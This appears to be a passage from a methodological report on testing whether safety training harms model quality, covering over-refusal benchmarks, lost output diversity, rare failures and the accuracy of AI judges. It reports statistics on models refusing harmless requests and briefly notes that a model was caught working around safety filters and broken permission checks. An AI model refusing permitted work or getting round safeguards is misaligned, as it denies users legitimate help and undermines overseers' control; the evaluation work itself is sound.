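Measured over-refusal depends heavily on the prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. The company's recent models refused between 0% and 1.5% of them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it covered also refuse very few of the prompts in the classic over-refusal tests. Most current models have learned to answer the well-known harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a request to "kill" a computer process, so a developer who uses only those may miss a rise in refusals on other prompts.

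Different tests also rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked models on newly generated borderline prompts, and its ranking agreed fairly well with OR-Bench's but hardly at all with XSTest's. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84, so a developer whose safety scores have just improved has particular reason to check for over-refusal. Anthropic found that on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

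A good way to build such a set is to write harmless and dangerous versions of the same request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 groups of three protein-design prompts. Within each group, only the target changes, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe to a toxin or another tightly controlled agent. If a model refuses all three versions equally often, it is reacting to the subject rather than the danger. Across 19 leading models, refusal rates on these prompts ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than its predecessors at telling the versions apart and no better at refusing the dangerous ones. The benchmark also includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models did not refuse them.

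The developer also has to know whether a filter or the model refused a prompt. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and concluded that the refusals reflect how users reach the model more than the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* could separate filter blocks from model refusals for Claude Opus 5. On the hard portion of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts before they reached the model, and the model refused another 6.2%. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of safety training should run both models without the filters, or with the same ones. The developer needs a second run on the finished product to know what users will experience.

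Counting refusals by searching for typical opening phrases can give the wrong rate. A program that did this put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, against 20.9% when a judge read the answers, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then helped anyway. For Opus 5, which tends to refuse conversationally, the program found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%. If safety training changes how a model phrases its refusals, the phrase count can rise while refusals fall, or the reverse, so somebody should read a sample of answers from the models with and without the training.

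### What one pair of answers cannot show

Some losses would escape a perfect judge with perfect prompts, because they do not exist in any single pair of answers.

Comparing answers one pair at a time can miss a loss of variety. A model that writes the same excellent story every time would win nearly every comparison against a model that writes a different, slightly weaker story each time, but a class of 30 pupils who asked it for a story would all receive the same one. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a similar pattern in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt. In creative writing, the fully trained versions won more than 97% of pairwise comparisons against the version that had only learned to predict text. But the variety of the stories,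 measured by how far apart their meanings were, fell by about 63%. The 16 stories amounted to about seven distinct ones before the later training and fewer than three after it.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the share of questions on which a model's ten separate answers all meant the same thing. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 1.0% before the later training to 28.5% after it. The effect varied widely between models, and the share was 5.5% in a small Llama model and 1.0% in a Mistral model. Such repetition matters beyond creative writing because a common way to detect a guess is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Liu found that this check works no better than chance on questions where the model always repeats itself.

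These studies measured all the later training together, so safety training may not be the cause. Liu traced the change to training on preferred and rejected answers, whereas *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers were already strikingly alike after supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage responsible depended on the training data. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) comes closest to testing safety training alone. It used open models to predict survey answers and compared them with versions whose safety training had been removed. Without safety training, the answers varied more in one model and less in another.

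Some loss of variety is also welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that this accounted for more than half the loss on one set of programming problems. To measure the rest, the developer can have each model answer the same open-ended prompts ten or more times and compare how much each model's answers vary. Where answers can be right or wrong, the developer can compare only the right ones.

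Rare severe failures are another blind spot. Suppose the safety-trained model answers 300 prompts and never does anything disastrous. If the true rate of disasters were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Zero failures in 300 prompts is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations. In general, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. Even if some failures did appear, they would barely change the win rate, since a loss for deleting a user's files counts the same as a loss for a clumsy sentence. A 1% rate of disasters would lower the win rate by half a point.

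The failures that worry developers can be much rarer than that. Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught the Mythos 5.1 model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A developer would need about 30,000 random prompts without a failure to rule out a rate of 0.01%. Writing prompts that invite the failure is usually better, although the failure rate on those prompts is not the rate users will see.

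Errors can also build up over a long session. If a task takes 100 steps and the model completes each one correctly 99.5% of the time, it finishes about 61% of tasks without an error. If safety training lowers the rate per step to 99%, it finishes about 37%. To detect that change, a comparison of single steps would have to pick up one more ruined answer in every 200, which shifts the win rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Models often recover, but a refusal in the middle of an automated task may end it. Weidener and colleagues make this point about protein design, where a model may have to run several other programs in sequence.

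Long conversations can also reveal changes in behaviour. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. That is a fault in safety rather than quality, but a test that stops after one answer cannot find faults of either kind that appear only later in a conversation.

### Two incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has twice published accounts of quality problems that its evaluations missed. Neither case involved safety training, and the accounts don't specify whether a judge graded the evaluations.

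Anthropic explained in April that the decline in quality in spring 2026 had three separate causes, all in Claude Code and related products. On 4 March the company lowered the model's default amount of thinking, because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown much faster answers but slightly lower intelligence, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The company had seen this loss in testing but misjudged how much it mattered.

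The second cause was a bug. On 26 March Anthropic changed the program to discard the model's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The program was supposed to do this once, but it did so again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff, and finding it took more than a week. Because it affected only resumed sessions, no set of fresh single prompts, however large, could have revealed it.

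The third was the limit on reply length, which had passed weeks of testing. It held the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Engineers found the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only when they removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The earlier tests may have been accurate about what they covered.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to these instructions, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

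The earlier incident, which Anthropic described in September 2025, came from three faults in the systems that ran its models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic said its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests would also have hidden the early stage. Even if every misdirected request had produced a useless answer, that 0.8% would have lowered a win rate by only 0.4 points.

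### A procedure

The developer can start by listing the losses that this particular training might cause, using the training data and complaints about earlier versions as guides. For example, training on thousands of short refusals might weaken the model's reasoning, and training on examples about biology might worsen its answers to harmless biology questions. The developer can then choose separate prompts and a separate measure for each loss, preferably a measure that does not depend on a judge's opinion.

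| Possible loss | Prompts | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Worse everyday answers | A sample of what users currently ask | Win rate from a judge |
| Weaker reasoning | Mathematics, science and programming problems hard enough that the baseline model fails some | Share correct, checked against known answers or by running the code |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects, from several sources and in every language users write in | Share that the baseline model answered and the safety-trained model refuses |
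| Withheld knowledge | Questions on sensitive subjects with known answers | Share correct, counting a refusal as wrong |
| Less variety | Open-ended requests, with ten or more answers from each model | Spread of the answers within each model |
| Rare severe failures | Many prompts that invite the failure | Number of failures, with an upper limit on the rate |
| Faults in long sessions | Whole tasks with many steps, including sessions resumed after a break | Share of tasks finished correctly |

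Each measure also needs its own margin, set beforehand.

Running seven tests instead of one changes the risk of a mistake, and the right correction depends on the claim. If the developer will announce "no degradation" only when all seven non-inferiority tests pass, no correction is necessary. If the model is unacceptably worse on even one measure, that test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all seven pass is also at most 5%. But requiring all seven to pass makes an undamaged model more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 48% chance of passing all seven.

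A developer who wants to make a separate claim for each measure that passes does need a correction. If a model's true loss is exactly at the margin on all seven measures, seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of producing at least one false pass. Holm's method reduces this to at most 5%. The developer orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 7, the second with 0.05 ÷ 6, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Only the measures before that point pass. The same correction applies to seven ordinary tests for a significant loss, where the risk is a false alarm.

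None of these corrections works if the developer drops a measure after seeing its result. The developer should list the measures in the same dated note as the margins and include every one in the report.

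## Choose a judge that can detect the loss, and test it on known losses

The calculations so far assume that the judge always recognises the better answer. Real judges make mistakes, and even mistakes that favour neither model pull the win rate towards 50%.

### How mistakes shrink a loss

Suppose that one of the two answers is always truly better, and that the judge picks it with probability q, whichever model wrote it. If w is the true win rate, the safety-trained model can win a comparison in two ways. Its answer is better and the judge sees this, or its answer is worse and the judge gets it wrong:

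observed win rate = w × q + (1 − w) × (1 − q) = 50% + (2q − 1) × (w − 50%)

The measured win rate's distance from 50% is the true distance multiplied by 2q − 1. This shrinkage is called attenuation. The factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that picks at random, which reports parity between any two models. With q = 0.65 the factor is 0.3, so a true win rate of 44%, 6 points below parity, appears as 48.2%.

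This model should fail the non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. The table shows its chance of passing, using the 90% interval and assuming no ties.

| Prompts | Chance of passing with a perfect judge | Chance of passing with q = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | over 99% |

Using more prompts normally makes a wrong verdict less likely, but here it makes one almost certain, because the interval narrows around 48.2%, well above the 45% threshold. This judge would report 45% only if the true win rate were about 33%. The test can therefore rule out only losses of about 17 points or more, even if the developer believes it has ruled out a loss of 5.

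A noisy judge makes real improvements harder to detect, even though it makes a test for "no worse" easier to pass. With the same judge, a true win rate of 56% appears as 51.8%, and the chance that 1,000 prompts yield a significant improvement falls from about 98% to about 31%. If the two models are equally good, the observed win rate still averages 50%, so the risk of falsely claiming an improvement stays at 5%. Exaggerated claims also become less likely, because a true gain of 4 points appears as 1.2 and is hard to present as a gain of more than 5.

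Ties also shrink the measured loss. If each tie counts as half a win, the factor becomes the share of pairs the judge gets right minus the share it gets wrong. A judge that is right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 10% and calls the rest ties has a factor of 0.5, the same as a judge that never ties and has q = 0.75.

A developer who knows the factor can tighten the margin accordingly. To rule out a true loss of 5 points with q = 0.65, the judge's win rate would have to be reliably above 48.5%. This works only if q is accurate for the answers being compared, and establishing that usually requires human labels.

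### When models outgrow the judge

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models improve but the judge stays the same. They cleaned up a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, kept the 4,181 with exact answers, and gave them to five leading models of late 2025. Two judges, Omni-Judge (which came with the original problem set) and the newer GPT-5 mini, compared the models' final answers with the reference answers.

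The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and set aside those with a faulty problem or reference answer. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal, such as the same fraction simplified differently.

The 96.4% sounds worse than it is, because the judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. But the disagreements affected the models' scores unevenly, especially on the hardest problems. On the easiest problems, Omni-Judge put each model's accuracy between 1.5 and 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did. On the hardest, it put one model 12 points lower and another 3.9 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. These judges graded single answers against a key, so the figures do not give a value for q. Still, a judge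 that mistakes an unfamiliar correct answer for an error would probably do the same when comparing two answers.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could tell a right answer from a wrong one written in the same style. To make the pairs, the researchers asked GPT-4o hard questions several times each and kept 350 that it had answered both correctly and incorrectly. Judges saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as failures. GPT-4o itself scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% when told to work out its own answer first. Tan and colleagues described the first score as no better than guessing, but a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs. The best judge, o3-mini, scored 80.9%.

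Those scores are now out of date. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench in spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.4% right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 95.6%. GPT-4o got 66.7%, partly because the scoring rule was different, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

A judge that can tell GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones may still struggle to do so with a 2026 model's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers, but fell to 44.8% when Tan and colleagues built the pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answers. A developer whose judge is about as capable as the model under test faces a similar problem.

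A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to its ability to detect a loss in quality. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, all of them agreed with the humans on 79% to 85% of pairs. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively wrong, the same judges' scores ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. After correction for chance agreement, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

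Specially trained judges can also go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three open models to judge mathematics answers written by older, weaker models. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining them on the newer answers improved their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Developers should therefore retest a judge before using it on a newer model.

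Very small models can fail as judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models on pairs of answers in which the better one was known. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on the difficult chat pairs and on the safety pairs, even when it reasoned first. Reasoning before the verdict raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, by about 10 points on average and less than doubled the computation.

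The exception was safety, where written criteria helped the largest model more than reasoning did. Its accuracy rose from 84% to 95% with the criteria and to 88% with reasoning. The criteria included how to treat refusals of harmless requests. A developer checking the effects of safety training should probably write such criteria down instead of relying on a capable judge to infer them.

### Judging and answering are different skills

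The judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the models it compares, because it sees two finished answers, and spotting a mistake can be easier than avoiding one. Tan and colleagues checked this by asking the judges to solve the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems but picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. In programming, it solved 74% of the problems but judged only 60% of the pairs correctly. Across all subjects, the two abilities were about equal, but an equal score is less impressive for judging because there are only two answers to choose from.

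In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions and then decide whether other models' answers to the same questions were correct. Models that answered better generally judged better. But a model's ability to answer a particular question only weakly predicted whether it would correctly judge another model's answer to it. After the researchers controlled for whether the judged answer was correct, the correlation between answering and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5.

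One reason was that the judges were too lenient. Mistral Large 2, for example, overestimated the share of correct answers by 22 percentage points. A judge that approves nearly every answer will be right about most of the correct ones, whether or not it understands the question.

Lin and colleagues also had each judge compare the answer with a solution the judge had written earlier. This raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average, but on the broadest set of questions it improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. A judge can reject a correct answer because its own solution is wrong.

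There is some evidence that a model is worse at judging repairs to flaws it cannot fix unaided. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash repair flawed answers and also judge another model's repairs. Gemini picked the successful repair 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the flaw unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed to be told about the flaw. A judge related to the model under test may therefore miss the errors that model makes.

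Leaderboard position, then, is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist of judges, but a poor way to choose between them.

### Measure accuracy on close pairs

A judge's q depends on the pairs it compares, and will usually be lower on close pairs, as it was for GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' tests. A developer who measures a q of 0.95 on easy pairs would expect a true loss of 6 points to appear as 5.4 points. If q is 0.65 on the pairs in the real comparison, the loss will appear as 1.8 points.

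*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured how consistently six small AI judges ranked 200 school texts by ease of understanding. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and teachers' ratings supplied the true gap between the texts. Gemma-3-12B gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of pairs in the quarter with the largest gaps, but for only 57% in the quarter with the smallest.

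When a verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so Gemma was right only half the time on the 43% of the closest pairs where this happened. Even if it was right on all of the other 57%, its accuracy q on the closest pairs was at most 78.5%, and the factor 2q − 1 was at most 0.57.

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about close pairs, because getting the distant pairs right matters most when ranking many texts or models. In their data, a judge's consistency on distant pairs predicted the accuracy of its ranking far better than its consistency on close pairs did. They add that close pairs matter more when the models on a leaderboard perform alike. Comparing one model before and after safety training is an extreme case, because it involves only two models, which started out the same.

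How close two responses are also depends on the kind of loss. A judge can easily tell a refusal from a full answer, even if both come from nearly identical models, but telling a proof with a subtle gap from a sound one is hard. The developer therefore needs a separate estimate of q for each kind of loss the judge is supposed to catch.

### What a second judge adds

One way to check a judge is to repeat the comparison with another judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how much this helps. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the main results. They took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers, and had five judges compare the same answers. The votes covered nine models, which make 36 possible pairs.

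Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 34 of the 36 pairs in the same order as the voters did. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each matched the voters on 30 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna matched them on 21. Guessing would average 18. Han and Kim had wrongly predicted that the rankings would stay largely the same when the judge changed.

A low score here does not prove a judge is bad. Each vote is one person's preference, and the larger Claude models may weigh correctness more heavily than casual voters do. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result. Still, a developer could have reached quite different conclusions about the same models by picking a different judge.

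The voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 and got the same one wrong, so using both added nothing. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Accepting only the conclusions that Luna and Haiku shared removed most of Luna's errors but left just eight conclusions, seven of them right. A second judge helped expose a bad one, but agreement between two judges did not show whether the second had added anything.

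The value of a panel depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If three judges each have q = 0.65 and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 72% of the time, and with nine such judges this rises to about 83%. If all nine miss the same losses, the majority is right 65% of the time, the same as one judge.

Judges often make the same errors. In Han and Kim's data, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of this overlap must come from odd votes that any sensible judge would disagree with. But the majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judge, and Han and Kim cite a study by Kohli that found the same for a panel judging logical relations between sentences.

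When two judges both find no difference, their agreement is particularly weak evidence that quality held, because neither may be able to follow the proofs. Agreement on a loss at least shows that each judge can detect something. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors and the gain from combining judges as things to measure in their own right. A developer can measure both by testing two judges on the same known losses. If each judge misses 35% of the losses and their errors are independent, about 12% will be missed by both. If 30% are missed by both, the second judge catches few losses that the first one missed.

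### A check from drug trials

An insensitive comparison lacks what medicine calls assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The guideline ICH E10, which drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States adopted around 2000, defines the term this way.

Suppose a trial finds that a new antidepressant is no worse than an established one. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, perhaps because the patients skipped doses or would have recovered anyway. The result would look the same in both cases. A trial that finds one drug better than another does not have this problem, because finding a difference shows that the trial could detect one.

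The most direct remedy is to add a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect, so its finding that the new drug is no worse counts as evidence. When a placebo would be unethical, investigators have to rely on earlier trials that reliably detected the established drug's effect, and run the new trial the same way.

Judge benchmarks resemble the earlier trials because they show what a judge could do with other answers, under other instructions. A positive control, which is a comparison that includes a quality loss the developer introduced on purpose, resembles the placebo group. It harms nobody and takes few resources, so developers have little excuse for leaving it out.

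### Building the controls

Negative controls check that the judge does not report differences that don't exist. The simplest is to show the judge the same answer twice, which should produce a tie. Another is to sample two sets of answers from the baseline model and compare them as if they came from different models. The judge will rightly prefer one answer in many of these pairs, but the win rate should be close to 50%. If it is not, something in the procedure is treating the two sets differently.

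Positive controls should come in several sizes, since a judge that notices a disaster may still miss a loss near the margin.

| Control | How to make it | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | Show one answer twice | Declare a tie |
| Baseline against itself | Sample two sets of answers from the baseline model | Give a win rate near 50% |
| Inserted errors | Change a fact, number or condition in a good answer | Prefer the original |
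| Removed steps | Delete one necessary step, then two, then three | Prefer the original, more reliably as more steps go |
| Mixed-in answers | Replace 10%, 20% and 40% of the baseline's answers with wrong ones from a weaker model | Give a lower win rate each time |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted four kinds of error into answers: reversed cause and effect, a missing essential detail, a swapped name or number, and a reversed condition. In one of their examples, a command for deleting inactive accounts loses its final clause and deletes every account. Somebody has to check that such edits do real damage. Human checkers found that the edits spoiled 92% of answers in a sample of mostly technical questions but 59% in creative writing, presumably because changing a detail doesn't always make a story worse.

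Mixing in ruined answers tests the whole comparison, including the margin and the number of prompts. If the developer ruins 20% of the answers, the true win rate is 40%, and a test with a 5-point margin should fail the model. With q = 0.65, the judge would report about 47%. At 10,000 prompts, the lower end of the 90% interval would be about 46%, above the 45% cutoff, so the ruined model would pass. The developer would then know not to trust the same test when it passed the real model.

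Pairing every damaged answer with its original is a more efficient way to estimate q. If the judge gets 320 of 400 such pairs right, the estimate of q is 0.80, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The control pairs should go through the same procedure as the real ones and be mixed in at random, so that the judge cannot tell which pairs are controls.

Judges have not done well in published tests of this kind. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, FBI, in which judges often failed to notice deliberate damage to the facts, reasoning, coherence or instruction following of good answers. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with research agents, AI systems that search for evidence and write long reports. They inserted a single failure into the agent's reasoning, tool use or final report, and asked judges to score the damaged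 and undamaged versions separately.

The best judge gave the undamaged version a higher score in 45.7% of the reasoning cases, 54.5% of the tool cases and 47.5% of the reports. Equal scores counted as misses, so these judges were not necessarily doing worse than chance. The results mainly show how easily judges miss one error in a long document. When the judges scored only the relevant step or passage, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose from 24% to 55% for agents' working steps and from 33% to 57% for reports. For long answers, a developer may therefore gain more from having the judge score each part separately than from using a better judge, though some failures, such as drifting off topic, were easier to see in the whole document.

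### The dark current study

A judge can pass every negative control and still be nearly useless. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness. In a judge, the equivalent is a preference between two identical answers.

One test used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public set of answers labelled better or worse, taking 17 from each of six categories. For each question, the judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of that answer, and also with a worse answer of similar length. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, acted as judges, each under a neutral instruction and a strict one.

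None of the four combinations made a single false choice between identical answers. With 102 pairs, that puts the true rate of false choices below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The results on the other pairs were quite different:

| Judge and instruction | False choices on identical pairs | Better answer | Tie | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 0.5% | 17.2% |
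| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 32.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 6.9% | 13.7% |

Under the strict instruction, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer only 58.8% of the time, mostly because it called a third of the pairs ties. When it did choose, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% under the neutral instruction. But its attenuation factor, the share right minus the share wrong, was lower, at 0.51 compared with 0.65. With a factor of 0.51, a true win rate of 44% would have appeared as about 46.9%.

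The extreme case is a judge that always declares a tie. It never prefers one of two identical answers, and it gives every model a win rate of exactly 50% with no sampling error, so any model would pass any non-inferiority test.

Usami and colleagues had set their pass marks in advance. A judge needed a false-choice rate below 5% on identical pairs, and the lower confidence limit on its rate of picking the better answer had to be at least 75%. Both neutral combinations passed and both strict ones failed, though Qwen3.6 missed by only half a percentage point. A judge that picked the better answer in exactly 75% of pairs and the worse one in the rest would make every loss look half its real size, so a developer should use the margin to work out how accurate the judge must be.

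A judge can also fail by preferring one of two identical answers. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral instruction picked the better answer 89% of the time, but it also picked a winner in 2 of 102 identical pairs. That is about 2%, but 102 pairs are too few to be confident that the true rate is below 5%.

In a larger test with 485 new questions, Qwen3.5-35B passed both marks under both instructions. But on questions about following precise instructions, it agreed with the benchmark's labels on only 38% of comparisons under the strict instruction. A developer who relied on the overall pass would not have known that the judge was unsuited to detecting that kind of loss. Some of the labels may be wrong, but they would have to be wrong very often to account for 38%.

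Judges did much better on small programs. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 sets of programs, each with a correct program, an equivalent one and a faulty one, and checked them on every permitted input. Three newer judges declared ties on all the identical and equivalent pairs, and Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b picked the correct program over the faulty one at least 95% of the time. Because the programs were simple and the judges and instructions had also changed, the result mainly shows that the same judge can pass both kinds of control. It does not show how judges would do on essays or harder code.

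### Do artificial losses resemble real ones?

An answer with an inserted error matches the original everywhere else, so the judge has only one difference to notice. Safety training can change an answer's tone, length, structure and caution all at once, which makes an error harder to notice among the other changes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues have the best evidence on how much this matters. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose good answers over copies with an inserted error 97% to 99% of the time. They then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, try to improve the damaged answers, once with a user's comment about the error and once without. In 205 cases, only the answer written with the comment fixed the error. The judge chose that answer over the unfixed one just 54.6% of the time. The errors were of the same kind as before, but the answers now also contained other changes, many of them to style.

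When the flawed answers and complaints came from real conversations, the judge preferred the version that dealt with the complaint only 34% of the time. This figure needs more caution because a model labelled which version had fixed the problem, and its labels matched a human's well for the inserted errors but poorly for the real complaints. The judge could also declare a tie, so the remaining cases were not all wrong choices. Even so, the drop from 97% to 54.6% is large enough that a developer should treat accuracy on minimal edits as an upper limit.

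Artificial losses can also be harder to spot than real ones. For example, one altered number in a ten-page report is much less visible than a refusal. The controls should cover the losses the developer is worried about and be about as hard to spot as those losses.

There are two good ways to make them more realistic. The first is to apply JudgeBench's method to the baseline model. The developer samples several answers to questions with known solutions and pairs the right answers with the wrong ones. The wrong answers then contain errors the model actually makes, written in its own style.

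The second is to damage a copy of the baseline with crude safety training, such as training on the short refusals that Huang and colleagues used. Saving the model at several points during this training would give copies with different degrees of quality loss, and tests with known answers could measure each loss without the judge. A judge that cannot distinguish these copies from the baseline is unlikely to detect milder damage of the same kind.

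The results of any control apply only to the exact set-up that produced them. Usami and colleagues consider it a new judge if the model version, the instructions, the settings or the program that reads the verdict changes. In one of their runs, a third of the responses were unusable because the model wrapped its verdicts in formatting marks that the program did not accept.

If a judge misses a control with a loss about the size of the margin, the developer can supply reference answers, split long answers into parts or try another judge, and then repeat the controls. If none of these works, the comparison cannot support a claim about that kind of loss, and the developer needs a measure that does not use a judge.

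## Control for answer order and decide how to count ties

An AI judge can prefer an answer because of where it appears, a tendency called position bias. To measure it, the developer shows the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. At least one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair must be wrong.

Zheng and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on pairs of similar answers, both from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75% of pairs, partly because it was biased toward the label "Assistant A". As with Brocai and Becker's school texts, verdicts changed with the order less often when the gap in quality was large. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker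 LLaMA-13B, and on 67.5% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1.

Newer judges do better, but on close pairs they still often reverse their verdicts when the answers are swapped. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used 419 pairs in which one answer objectively followed the instruction better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used length-matched summaries of 200 news articles and allowed no ties. The ranges for its judges cover two prompt layouts.

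| Judge | Pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | One answer clearly better | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One answer clearly better | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | One answer clearly better | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | One answer clearly better | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Similar summaries | 24% to 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | Similar summaries | 27% to 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Similar summaries | 28% to 46% |
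| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Similar summaries | 33% to 53% |

A comparison of one model before and after safety training is probably more like the summaries. Most of these judges are small or cheap models, so a developer with a stronger judge needs to measure its flip rate separately.

The direction of the bias depends on the prompt as well as the judge. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the bias also varied with the task. It chose the first answer 52.5% of the time in Yin's English comparisons. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the same position in both orders on 795 pairs, and on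 794 of them that was the second position.

Some flips are not caused by answer order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges changed some verdicts when they received the same input again, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, checked for this by repeating 100 comparisons in the same order. None of their four small open judges changed a verdict, whereas swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge. The check takes 100 extra calls and shows how much of the flip rate would occur without swapping the answers.

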